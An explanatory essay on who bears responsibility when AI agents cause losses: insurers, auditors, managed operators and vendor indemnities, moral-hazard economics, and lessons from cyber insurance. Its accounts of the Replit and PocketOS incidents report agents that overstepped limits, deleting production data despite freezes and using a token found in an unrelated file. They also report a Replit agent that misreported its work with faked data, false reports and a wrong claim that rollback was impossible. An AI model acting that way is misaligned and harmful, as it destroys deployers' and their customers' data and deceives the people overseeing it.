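# Paying others to answer for AI agents: insurance, certification and managed operation

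## What can be handed over when an AI agent runs a system

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as changing software or moving money, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent with access to a server can delete a file itself, while a chatbot can only draft the command for a person to run. Companies use agents to write and release software, maintain servers, answer customers and place orders, and these actions may take effect before any employee has looked at them. Several kinds of business now offer to take on part of the responsibility for what agents do. Insurers promise to pay for losses that agents cause, auditors test and certify agents, service firms run agents under contract, and some sellers of agents agree to cover certain claims against their customers.

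All of these arrangements involve three roles. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations. The agent vendor builds and sells the agent, usually on top of another company's model. The model provider, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, supplies the AI model the agent runs on. One company can fill two roles, as OpenAI does when it sells a coding agent that runs on its own models. Often a cloud host also rents out the servers and storage on which the agent acts.

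Many deployers rely on very few model providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80 percent of deployments depend on just three providers. The lead author and several others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance and certification for agents, and other co-authors work for insurers and brokers. The paper's figures are useful, but its case for insurance also promotes products that these companies sell.

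### Four things a deployer may try to pass on

The work of running the system consists of setting the agent's permissions, watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The cost of failure is the money lost through a mistake. It consists of first-party loss, which the deployer itself suffers, such as lost sales or the cost of rebuilding data, and third-party loss, which others suffer and for which the deployer is liable. Vouching for safety means examining the agent and stating that it meets some standard, so that others can rely on that statement. Legal answerability means being the party that a court or regulator can hold to account.

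A deployer can easily pass on one of these while keeping the other three. In June 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, revised its contract to cover AI tools acting on customers' accounts. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) explains that the customer is responsible for what an outside agent does once the customer has given it access, and for what Vercel's own AI services do on the customer's behalf. Vercel answers the objection that its own AI might make a mistake that costs the customer money by saying that the customer's settings determine what the AI may do, and that customers should check its output before relying on it. Vercel's software therefore does some of the work, while the customer keeps most of the cost and the answerability. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which sells a coding agent, likewise leave the customer to judge whether the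 output suits its purpose and where a human should review it.

Deployers can buy four broad kinds of arrangement. One is an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay another party's losses or legal liabilities.

| | The work | The cost of failure | Vouching for safety | Legal answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | No | Yes, within the terms of the policy | Only indirectly, by agreeing to cover the agent | No, though it may pay for lawyers and settlements |
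| Auditor | No | No, unless the audit itself was negligent | Yes | No |
| Managed operator | Yes | Only as far as its contract promises | Sometimes, by guaranteeing a result | In part; the deployer's own duties remain |
| Vendor's indemnity | No | Yes, for the kinds of claim it lists | No | No; the vendor pays, but the deployer can still face the claim |

The last column has the fewest entries. A contract between a retailer and its agent vendor does not bind shoppers, so a shopper whose order has gone missing can still make a claim against the retailer. The contract determines only which company reimburses the other afterwards.

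Auditors have a different weakness, which is that they collect their fee whether or not the agent later fails. Trout and colleagues centre their argument for insurance on this. They contend that assurance firms have no financial stake in proportion to the risk they assess, whereas an insurer loses money on a bad judgement and so has a reason to find out which precautions work. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because an insurer that fears a loss can also raise its price, exclude that kind of loss or decline the customer, none of which makes the agent safer by itself.

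AIUC combines two of the columns. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes its launch in July 2025 with a safety standard called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and liability cover priced by how safe the agent is. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance is valuable mainly because it gives companies a financial reason to make their agents less risky. He compared the scheme to drivers getting better rates for cars with airbags.

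### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In the same month, a widely reported accident showed what happens when a deployer hands over the work and little else. Replit sells a platform on which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs it, which users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs, began using Replit that July to build an application for his company. Replit both supplied the agent and hosted the application and its data.

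Lemkin was delighted with Replit at first. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), which draws on his posts, he built a prototype in a few hours. Three and a half days into his next project, he had been charged $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan and did not mind. But on 18 July he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports.

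Then the agent deleted the live production database that the application depended on, removing the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was to change. The agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

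According to SaaStr, the agent responded to empty results from its database queries by running destructive commands. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, so commands that might have been harmless in a test reached real records. SaaStr accepts part of the blame because it had never occurred to its team that the two were the same. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and no setting on the platform could enforce it.

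When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part", a line that many headlines repeated. The confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model generated it in reply to an accusing question. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state because every version was gone. He tried on 19 July, and the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that undid database changes. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

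Published accounts disagree on the order of events. In their table of typical agent failures, Trout and colleagues write that the agent deleted the database and faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The Register lists a database of 4,000 fictional people among the agent's other errors, and places Lemkin's complaints about fake data before the deletion. An insurer settling a claim would have to establish the actual order.

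Replit reacted quickly. On 20 July its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit improved its restore function and gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked. These changes fixed most of the problems, but SaaStr noted that they still did not provide an enforceable freeze. On the day of Masad's post, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze.

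SaaStr's loss was small because the data was recovered. It bore the disruption and the hours its team had spent on the project and the recovery. NDTV reported that Masad promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", and Replit paid for its own repairs. If the data had been lost permanently, a customer might have received little more than such a refund. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause from Replit's September 2026 terms in *Limitation on all categories of damages*. The clause disclaims liability for both direct and indirect damages, as far as the law allows. The site has found similar clauses on 281 of the 343 platforms it follows. The September 2026 wording does not settle what SaaStr could have claimed in July 2025, but it shows that an agent vendor would like its customers to bear such losses.

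Replit separated the databases without a court or insurer having to push it. It had a commercial reason to act because the complaint was spreading among the people it sells to, and it could make the change itself because it ran both the agent and the database.

### When the roles belong to different companies

Those two things were separate in an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car-rental companies. PocketOS was the deployer, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a cloud host called Railway stored the data. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file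 and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume.

This time third parties suffered losses. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental companies no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

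Crane blamed Cursor for an agent that ignored its own safety rules, and Railway for letting every token delete anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that customers could not easily tell which one to choose. He also disclosed that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly did not. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both. PocketOS could have kept a separate backup, and Cursor could have blocked the command. But one of the simplest remedies was in Railway's control, although the customers stranded at the counter were another company's.

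### A worked example, and the insurer's vocabulary

The discussion from here on uses an invented case. A retailer uses an agent to maintain its cloud servers, and the agent deletes a live database. The retailer loses $600,000 in missed sales and the cost of rebuilding the data, and it owes customers another $400,000, for a total loss of $1 million.

Suppose the retailer had bought insurance. The premium is the price of the policy, usually for a year at a time. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the retailer bears before the insurer pays anything. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the cover.

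If the policy had a $100,000 deductible and paid at most $750,000, the retailer would recover $750,000 and bear the other $250,000. If it covered only liability to others, the insurer would pay $300,000 and the retailer would bear $700,000. The retailer might also recover nothing, because most cyber policies assume a security event such as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The retailer had deliberately given its agent the access it used.

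The loss ratio is the share of premium income that an insurer pays out in claims. If retailers like this one each paid $15,000 a year, a single claim of $750,000 would use up a year's premiums from 50 of them. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy so that another company covers part of their largest losses. A managing general agent is a firm that designs and sells policies backed by other insurers' capital, so the firm that judges a risk may not be the one that pays if the judgement is wrong.

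Several parties could have saved the retailer's database. The retailer could have kept a copy that the agent had no power to delete, the agent vendor could have made the agent wait for a person's approval, and the cloud host could have delayed the deletion by two days. An insurer or an auditor could have required any of these precautions beforehand, and a managed operator could have put them in place. But each precaution costs money or slows the work. Every contract that shifts the $1 million loss also changes what each party stands to lose by leaving a precaution out, and so affects whether the parties able to prevent the loss have a reason to do so.

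## How shifting a loss changes the care people take

The retailer in the example could have made its $1 million loss less likely by paying an engineer to reduce the agent's permissions, or staff to approve destructive commands at night. Economists call such effort and spending "care". The first few thousand dollars usually remove the obvious dangers, and each further dollar reduces the risk by less.

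To find how much care is worth buying, write x for the retailer's yearly spending on care, L for the loss, and p(x) for the probability of the loss in a year when the retailer spends x. The problem costs x + p(x)L a year on average: the care itself plus the expected loss. This total is lowest where

−p′(x)L = 1

p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. It is negative because care lowers the risk, so the left-hand side is the expected loss that one more dollar of care prevents. The retailer should keep spending as long as that figure exceeds a dollar. Steven Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* defines efficient care by the same condition.

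Suppose losing its database would cost the retailer L = $1 million, and spending x dollars a year on care makes the yearly chance of that loss p(x) = 0.2 exp(−x/50,000). With no care the chance is 20 percent, and every $34,700 spent halves it. The efficient amount of care is about $69,300 a year, which reduces the chance to 5 percent. Care and expected losses then total about $119,300 a year, compared with $200,000 with no care.

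These numbers are illustrative. A 20 percent risk is far higher than the $15,000 premium imagined earlier could cover, but it makes the effects easier to see. The retailer is also simpler than a real company. It faces one possible loss of fixed size, knows the curve p(x), cares only about average costs and can pay the whole million. A spare copy of the database doesn't change p(x), because it reduces the loss from a deletion but not the probability of one. Under these assumptions, an uninsured retailer would choose the efficient level of care on its own, because it bears the full cost of carelessness.

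### When an insurer pays part of the loss

Suppose an insurer pays a share a of the loss and the retailer bears the rest. The retailer's reason to take care also depends on whether care lowers its premium. Let t be the fraction of any saving in the insurer's expected payments that the retailer gets back as a lower premium. If t is 1, the insurer sees every precaution and prices it exactly. If t is 0, the retailer pays the same premium whatever precautions it takes.

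Take a dollar of care that prevents $4 of expected loss. It saves the retailer 4(1 − a) dollars in losses that it would have borne itself, and another 4at dollars in premium. The retailer therefore stops spending where

−p′(x)L[1 − a(1 − t)] = 1

The term in brackets is the share of the benefit of care that the retailer still receives. The remaining share, a(1 − t), measures moral hazard, which means that a party has less reason to take care when someone else bears the loss.

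| Share of loss covered (a) | Saving passed back in the premium (t) | Yearly spending on care | Risk of loss | Care plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $69,300 | 5% | $119,300 |
| 50% | 0 | $34,700 | 10% | $134,700 |
| 75% or more | 0 | $0 | 20% | $200,000 |
| 80% | 0.25 | $23,500 | 12.5% | $148,500 |
| 80% | 0.5 | $43,800 | 8.3% | $127,100 |
| 100% | 1 | $69,300 | 5% | $119,300 |

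The policy in the earlier example paid $750,000 of the $1 million, so *a* was 75 percent. On this curve, the first dollar spent on care prevents $4 of expected loss. A retailer that bears a quarter of the loss and gets no discount saves only $1 by spending that dollar, so it has no reason to spend anything on care. Care drops suddenly to zero because of the curve's shape. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, instead assumes that the very first precautions are enormously productive. On such a curve, care would shrink but not vanish.

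Full cover does not reduce care if the premium follows the risk exactly. If the premium reflects only half of any change in risk, full cover produces the same care as half cover at a flat price.

People worried about this effect long before economists analysed it. Shavell quotes a legal historian's remark that liability insurance would have been unthinkable at the start of the nineteenth century, and notes that the Soviet Union banned it. The modern analysis began with medical care. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a retrospective from Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts how Kenneth Arrow asked in 1963 why markets did not offer complete health insurance. Mark Pauly answered in 1968 that complete insurance may not be desirable, because insured patients seek more treatment when other policyholders share the bill. Pauly called this rational behaviour,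 not "moral perfidy", and Arrow accepted the point. The same reasoning applies to the retailer, whose managers need not be dishonest or lazy to cut a precaution that now costs the company more than it saves.

Pauly's argument left open what an insurer should do when it cannot see its customers' behaviour. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that the best accident policy under moral hazard includes a deductible. He also proved that any extra information about a hidden action, however imperfect, can make both sides of a contract better off. Even a rough measure of a deployer's precautions is therefore useful to an insurer of AI agents, if it adds information about care that the losses alone do not provide.

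Insurers who can't observe how careful their customers are can still encourage care by selling less cover, and customers may prefer that. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 percent. Customers with full cover have no reason to take the precaution, so full cover costs $10,000. A customer with $60,000 of cover has $40,000 at stake, so they take the precaution and pay a premium of $4,200. A customer who is not too afraid of risk will choose the smaller policy. Competition between insurers therefore limits moral hazard somewhat, because careless customers are expensive to cover.

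*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) analyzes how liability and insurance together affect care, both when insurers can observe it and when they can't. One of its conclusions complicates the usual complaint about moral hazard. If injurers can pay for all the harm they do and victims are fully compensated, banning insurance makes nobody better off, even if it would raise care. Injurers lose protection they valued, and victims gain nothing because they were already fully compensated. A drop in care is therefore weak evidence against insurance when injurers pay in full, but it matters much more when some of the harm is never compensated.

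### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Suppose a start-up sells an agent that could cost other companies $1 million. The start-up would owe all of it but has only $400,000 in assets, so that is the most it can lose. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it is liable for. Such a firm has too little reason to prevent that harm. On the same curve as before, the start-up treats the loss as $400,000, spends $23,500 on care and leaves a 12.5 percent risk.

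Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that when firms are liable for every accident they cause, those with fewer assets take less care and also enter businesses they should stay out of. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it can lose no more than $100 million.

Insurance can make a firm like this vendor, whose assets (A) are smaller than the loss it could cause (L), more careful. Without cover, the vendor spends on care until −p′(x)A = 1, where p(x) is the probability of the loss when it spends x. With full cover, only the premium gives it a reason to be careful, so it spends until −p′(x)Lt = 1, where t is the share of any saving in expected losses that the insurer passes back through the premium. Full cover therefore raises care only if t is greater than A/L,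 which is 0.4 for this vendor. If the insurer passes back half of any saving, the vendor's spending on care rises from $23,500 to $34,700. If the insurer passes back a quarter, the vendor spends nothing, and its victims face a 20 percent risk instead of the 12.5 percent they would face without cover.

This result assumes that the money for care does not come out of the $400,000. If it does, the vendor is partly spending money that would otherwise have gone to victims, so care effectively costs it less. This effect could in theory lead a poor firm to take too much care, though it fades as the probability of harm falls. Shavell credits the point to the economist T. Randolph Beard.

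The vendor also has little reason to buy the policy. Uninsured, it expects to spend $73,500 a year on care and losses. Full cover would raise that to $119,300, even if it were perfectly priced and sold at no profit. Sixty cents of every premium dollar would pay for harm that the vendor could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell proved that a firm that cares only about average costs will always decline such cover, and that a more cautious firm will buy it only if its assets exceed some threshold. This is the usual argument for compulsory cover, and it matters most for very large losses.

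A small liability policy can leave a person with less reason to be careful than no policy at all. Shavell's 2005 paper describes a person with $200,000 who faces a possible liability of $1 million and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover. An accident would ruin this person with or without the policy, but after paying the premium they have only $170,000 left to lose.

A negligence rule can partly replace the insurer in getting a vendor to take care. The example so far has assumed that the vendor is liable for any loss it causes. Under a negligence rule, it is liable only if it took less care than a court requires. If the court sets that standard at the efficient level of $69,300, the vendor with $400,000 will meet it, because doing so costs less than the $73,500 it expects to spend otherwise. A vendor with less than about $368,000 would find it cheaper to be negligent. The rule also depends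 on courts knowing what reasonable care over an AI agent is.

### Hidden differences and shared precautions

Moral hazard concerns what customers do once they have cover. Insurers face a separate problem with who buys it. Suppose that half of all retailers run agents with a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss each year, the other half run agents with a 20 percent chance, and an insurer cannot tell them apart. Full cover costs the insurer an average of $50,000 a year for each safer retailer and $200,000 for each riskier one. If it charges everyone $125,000, the safer retailers pay two and a half times their expected loss. As some of them leave, the average customer becomes riskier and the price has to rise, which drives out more. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy because the seller cannot tell customers apart. It also threatens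 certificates, because careless vendors gain the most from a certificate if they can obtain one.

Adverse selection requires customers who know something about their risk that the insurer does not. In *Modeling and pricing cybersecurity insurance with information asymmetry*, Hu, Ren and Zhang (2026) separate firms that know their own risk before signing from firms that learn it later or never. They point out that firms in emerging industries may have too few past incidents to judge their own risk. Many deployers of AI agents are probably in that position, which would keep adverse selection mild for now. A private safety audit could make it worse if the deployer sees a bad result and the insurer does not.

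So far, the model has had only one party that could take precautions, but both sides of a contract can often help prevent a loss. Suppose the retailer hires a managed operator to run its agent. The retailer can restrict what the agent may access, and the operator can require approval before deletions. Each precaution costs $30,000 a year and cuts the risk of the $1 million loss by five percentage points, so it reduces the expected loss by $50,000. If the two companies split the loss equally, each gains only $25,000 from its own precaution, less than it costs, so neither takes it. If the operator bears the whole loss, it requires approval, but the retailer doesn't restrict the agent's access.

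The operator and the retailer would each have to bear at least 60 percent of the loss for both to take precautions, but their shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Economists call this two-sided moral hazard. A contract that only divides the loss cannot solve it in this example. The companies would need terms that reward the precautions themselves, such as a clause cancelling the operator's promise to pay if the retailer gave the agent unrestricted access, and a way to check whether the precautions were taken.

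An operator whose fee depends on a retailer's servers staying up is in a similar position to the repairman in an example from Holmstrom's paper. The repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the owner sees only when it breaks down. If the owner could watch the work, the best contract would pay a flat wage for a stated effort. Because the owner can't, the repairman's pay must rise with running time, so it depends partly on luck. With Holmstrom's numbers, the best contract then gets half the effort the owner could have had by watching.

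Insurers can also take less care when they bear less of a loss. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, asked why American doctors carried almost complete malpractice cover when the theory of moral hazard implies that they should bear part of each claim so that they take more care. She argued that when a doctor bears part of a claim, the insurer has less to lose and so less reason to fight the claim in court.

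Precautions by outsiders can also reduce the care a firm takes. In Hu and colleagues' cyber-insurance model, connected firms protect one another, and a firm does less to protect itself when its neighbours are well protected. PocketOS similarly depended on its cloud host for protection. A host that waits longer before deleting data makes its customers safer but gives them less reason to keep their own copies.

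### Whether insurers act as regulators

Insurers can limit these problems in several ways, and some scholars think the result amounts to private regulation. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that safety rules require information about who is doing what and how often it goes wrong, and that in some fields private insurers gather and use that information better than governments do. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators, unlike insurers, do not earn more when they perform well.

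Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do fight moral hazard, but that most of this effort only restores some of the care that insurance itself discourages. They argue that customers rarely end up safer than they would have been without a policy.

Ben-Shahar and Logue disagree with Abraham and Schwarcz partly about what to compare. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government agencies, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare insured firms with uninsured ones. An insurer could know far more about AI agents than any agency does and still leave a deployer less careful than it would have been without insurance. The comparison between insured and uninsured firms is the one that matters for a deployer deciding how closely to watch its agent once it is insured.

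Most of the insurers' tools fit into the model. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) sorts them into seven categories. The table follows the list in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which draws on Ben-Shahar and Logue. Cristian Trout, the AIUC employee who led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, states that two research organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, funded the 2025 paper and that AIUC did not.

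| What the insurer does | How it affects care | What it could mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves part of the loss with the customer | Lowers a | The retailer pays the first $100,000 |
| Prices each customer separately | Raises t | The premium falls if the agent cannot reach backups |
| Monitors customers | Raises t, if the price or terms respond | The insurer checks the agent's permissions every month |
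| Refuses cover, or attaches conditions to it | Sets a minimum for x | No policy without an approval step |
| Coaches customers or enforces a safety code | Makes each dollar of x prevent more | An engineer points out a badly stored password |
| Investigates claims and refuses some | Ties payment to care after the event | No payment if staff had switched off the approval step |
| Pays for safety research | Makes precautions cheaper or better | New software catches destructive commands |
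| Lobbies for stricter rules | Raises the legal minimum | Every cloud host must delay deletions |

Shavell observes that an insurer that cannot check a customer's care beforehand can still lead the customer to take efficient care by investigating claims. This works if the insurer can establish what the customer did and deny cover when the customer took too little care. AI agents often leave detailed logs, which should help. But the customer then risks a dispute over what the logs mean, even though it bought insurance to gain certainty.

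The historical evidence on whether insurers reduce risk is mixed. Trout's favourable examples include car insurers, who jointly fund an institute that rates vehicles for crashworthiness and develops safer designs. No single driver would pay for that research, but a few large insurers can agree to share the cost and benefit from fewer claims. On the other side, some insurers have set prices too low to win customers, and some have encouraged box-ticking or helped policyholders hide information. Trout admits that joint research like the car insurers' is the exception.

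### When cover could leave a firm more careful

Trout tries to move the debate beyond trading examples by asking when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He calls that outcome a net regulatory effect. He argues that something must be distorting firms' choices before they are insured, which leaves room for improvement. Insurers must then work hard enough, and well enough, to achieve that improvement.

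The retailer's formula shows that insurance can make a firm more careful only if something already distorts the firm's choice of care. The bracket 1 − a(1 − t) can never exceed 1, so pricing can at best leave a solvent, clear-sighted firm as careful as it was without insurance. But suppose that optimistic managers treat the $1 million loss as only $400,000. Without insurance, they will choose the same $23,500 of care as the judgment-proof vendor. Full cover will make them more careful if the premium passes back more than 40 percent of any saving, because a premium is a definite bill and leaves little room for optimism. However, the same managers will think the policy overpriced.

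Trout lists optimism and limited assets among the distortions that affect how much care companies take. Expecting a government rescue can also distort care, as can competition when a company bears the whole cost of safety research that its rivals can copy. Financial trouble can either raise or lower care, according to economists whose model Trout discusses. A firm that fears bankruptcy from a lawsuit may take more care than is efficient, since it would lose its future profits along with its present assets, while one that fears bankruptcy from poor sales will cut back on care to survive the year. Trout expects insurers to bring firms threatened by poor sales up to at least a minimum level of safety, but not to the efficient level.

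According to Trout, whether insurers realise the potential depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on market structure. His framework gives the direction of effects but not their size, as he does not try to measure the distortions or the corrections. It also deals mainly with accidents that only the injurer can prevent. That simplification fits a nuclear plant better than an AI agent, whose deployer, vendor and host can each stop the same deletion.

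For AI agents, the most useful part of the framework is its distinction between harm to a firm's customers and harm to outsiders. Customers can punish a dangerous product by paying less for it or going elsewhere, so the vendor has a reason to be careful even without a lawsuit. Shavell makes the same point but adds that customers must have some idea of the risk. Outsiders can't respond this way because they aren't buying the product, so the vendor's incentive to protect them comes mostly from liability, and insurers have more room to strengthen that incentive or, through moral hazard, weaken it.

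Trout concludes that insurance could improve safety most where catastrophes harm outsiders, and much less for small risks and harm to customers. He counts a serious bug that a coding agent introduces into a client's systems as harm to a customer. By that reasoning, insuring against everyday agent errors would do less to make agents safer than insuring against disasters, although everyday cover is easier to sell. Trout is a researcher at AIUC and had no commercial reason to reach this conclusion, which makes it more credible.

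The Replit deletion fits the distinction well, because a customer's public complaint was enough to change the product. The PocketOS deletion fits less well, because the people collecting their cars had never chosen Cursor or Railway and probably never heard of PocketOS. Any complaint they made could reach the agent vendor only through the rental companies and then PocketOS, and it weakened at each step.

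Customers also struggle to judge an agent before they buy it. Trout allows that insurers can help, because a warranty or certificate from a company that pays when it is wrong is more believable than the vendor's own assurance. Insurers may also finance research that no vendor would fund alone. They can do either only if they know something about the agent's safety that buyers do not.

Insurers that cannot tell safe agents from dangerous ones can still affect how much companies use agents. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that even a crude premium usually rises with the size of the business or the scale of deployment. Economists distinguish how much someone does something (the activity level) from how carefully they do it (care). A driver, for example, can reduce accidents by driving less or by driving more carefully. A premium charged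 per agent would give the retailer a reason to run fewer agents, but no reason to supervise each one better. Running fewer might be an improvement for a deployer that uses agents where they add little.

More troublingly, insurers may reduce claims without reducing harm. A liability insurer gains as much from defeating a claim as from preventing the accident behind it, and Trout concedes that spending on lawyers is sometimes a safer investment than spending on prevention. He reports that some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who kept forensic findings even from the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. In the model, L then includes only the harm that victims can prove and collect compensation for. An insurer that reduces that amount gives its customers less reason to take care, even if it prices the remaining liability accurately.

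## What cyber insurance did to security

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, stolen data and failed computer systems. Insurers have sold it as a separate product since 1998, according to *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023), a working paper on how companies prepare for attacks. Like insurers of AI agents now, cyber insurers could not easily see a customer's precautions and had few past claims to learn from, so the history of cyber insurance is a good test of the care model.

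In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that every company would buy insurance for its network and get a discount for replacing an insecure version of Windows with a more secure version of Linux. Woods and Moore trace what became of this forecast in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*. American and European officials took up the idea in reports from 2012 onwards, although a 2010 review of the research had found no quantitative studies of the market.

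### What insurers asked and what they charged for

The first policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report them and insurers therefore had some idea of how often they happened. Companies kept most other incidents quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

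Insurers sent applicants questionnaires about their security. Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND and several colleagues studied these forms, along with the policies and price formulas that American insurers file with state regulators. *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017) reproduces the abstract of an early version of the study, which covered more than 100 policies. The later version used 235 filings. Romanosky has since co-written *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with AIUC's staff, but these earlier findings are unfavourable to insurers.

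The policies were surprisingly alike. Romanosky's team had found every kind of loss that any policy covered after reading five of them, and every kind of exclusion after 13. The questionnaires had gaps, notably on the security of an applicant's suppliers, through whom many attackers had got in. Insurers typically asked for basic facts about the applicant's own technology, such as the number of computers and website addresses.

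The rate schedules, which set out how an insurer calculates a premium, are most relevant to the model. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on the expected loss. Others adjusted it for the customer's revenue or industry, and the more sophisticated ones also took security controls into account. Woods and Moore report that 45 percent of the pricing formulas left out security. Under those formulas, taking more care did not lower a customer's premium, so *t* was zero in the model.

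Underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price, can depart from a formula. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market. The underwriters gave discounts for a good overall impression of an applicant's security, but could not quantify the effect of any single control. One said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Larger applicants often skipped the form and answered questions by phone, and some questions went unanswered. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) also found a mismatch between the areas of security that underwriters considered important and the ones their forms asked about most.

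Even a diligent insurer would have struggled to learn which precautions worked, because in most industries fewer than 0.3 percent of firms had a recorded incident in a given year. Woods calculates that if a security product halved the rate of attacks, a randomised trial would need more than 8,600 organisations to detect the effect reliably. A single insurer was unlikely to detect such effects from its own claims, and insurers rarely pooled their data. Several large insurers set up a shared body, CyberAcuView, in 2021, according to Trout and colleagues.

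The discounts that did exist were too small to change security much, because most controls cost far more than they save in premiums. A discount therefore mainly rewards companies that already had the control. Woods and Moore compare this to a cinema's student discount, which nobody goes to university to get.

Competition led insurers to ask even fewer questions. Brokers, who arrange companies' insurance, steered applicants towards insurers with the easiest forms. Their commission is usually a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broad cover with few security conditions than by getting a careful client a lower price.

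### What a "yes" on the form is worth

Schwarcz and Wolff object that questionnaires miss how a company has set up its defences. Multi-factor authentication, for example, requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. A company that requires the code for reading email but not for logging in to its servers might tick "yes" to using it without lying outright.

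*Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health System* shows how a wrong answer can come to light. Columbia denied cover to Cottage, a Californian hospital group, because Cottage had left systems on their factory settings and was running old software that no longer received security fixes. Columbia argued that Cottage had stated otherwise on its application. The insurer had priced the policy for a better-run hospital group than the one it covered, and it raised the discrepancy only when it was time to pay.

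In the model, refusing such claims can encourage care. But Woods and Moore describe the Cottage dispute as the first of its kind and write that many people in the market thought a competent negotiator would have removed the clause. They found almost no policies that withdrew cover from customers who failed to install security updates.

Insurers had commercial reasons to be lenient. They sell a promise to pay, and an insurer that looks for faults after every breach will lose customers to one that doesn't. Woods and Moore recall Cuthbert Heath, the Lloyd's underwriter who made his name by offering to pay all claims from the 1906 San Francisco earthquake in full, without checking them.

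Strict enforcement after a security breach can also backfire. Card companies require shops to follow detailed rules for protecting payment data and fine those that break them. After nearly every well-known theft of card data, investigators concluded that the victim had broken the rules. Woods and Moore argue that this weakened the incentive to comply. A shop that expects investigators to find some fault whatever it does gains less from spending money on compliance.

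### Ransomware and the rush to minimum controls

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Claims for it jumped in 2019 and 2020, surprising insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Premiums at state-licensed insurers rose from $1.64 billion in 2019 to $2.97 billion in 2022, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2024), which represents American state regulators. Some customers also found that their policies excluded ransomware. Almost half of the policies in Romanosky's sample had excluded losses from extortion or ransom.

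Insurers then began to require precautions, and Trout writes that they reached a consensus on multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of an attack). They also began to scan customers' systems from outside throughout the year instead of relying on an annual form. Some partnered with cloud providers, which already hold much of the information an insurer wants.

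Multi-factor authentication was not new, and the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed before the surge already wanted to ask tougher questions. They were waiting for a "hard" market, in which cover is scarce and customers have to accept the insurer's terms, and the ransomware losses created one. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues argue that reinsurers and oversight bodies should have demanded minimum controls earlier, and that doing so would have reduced the surge.

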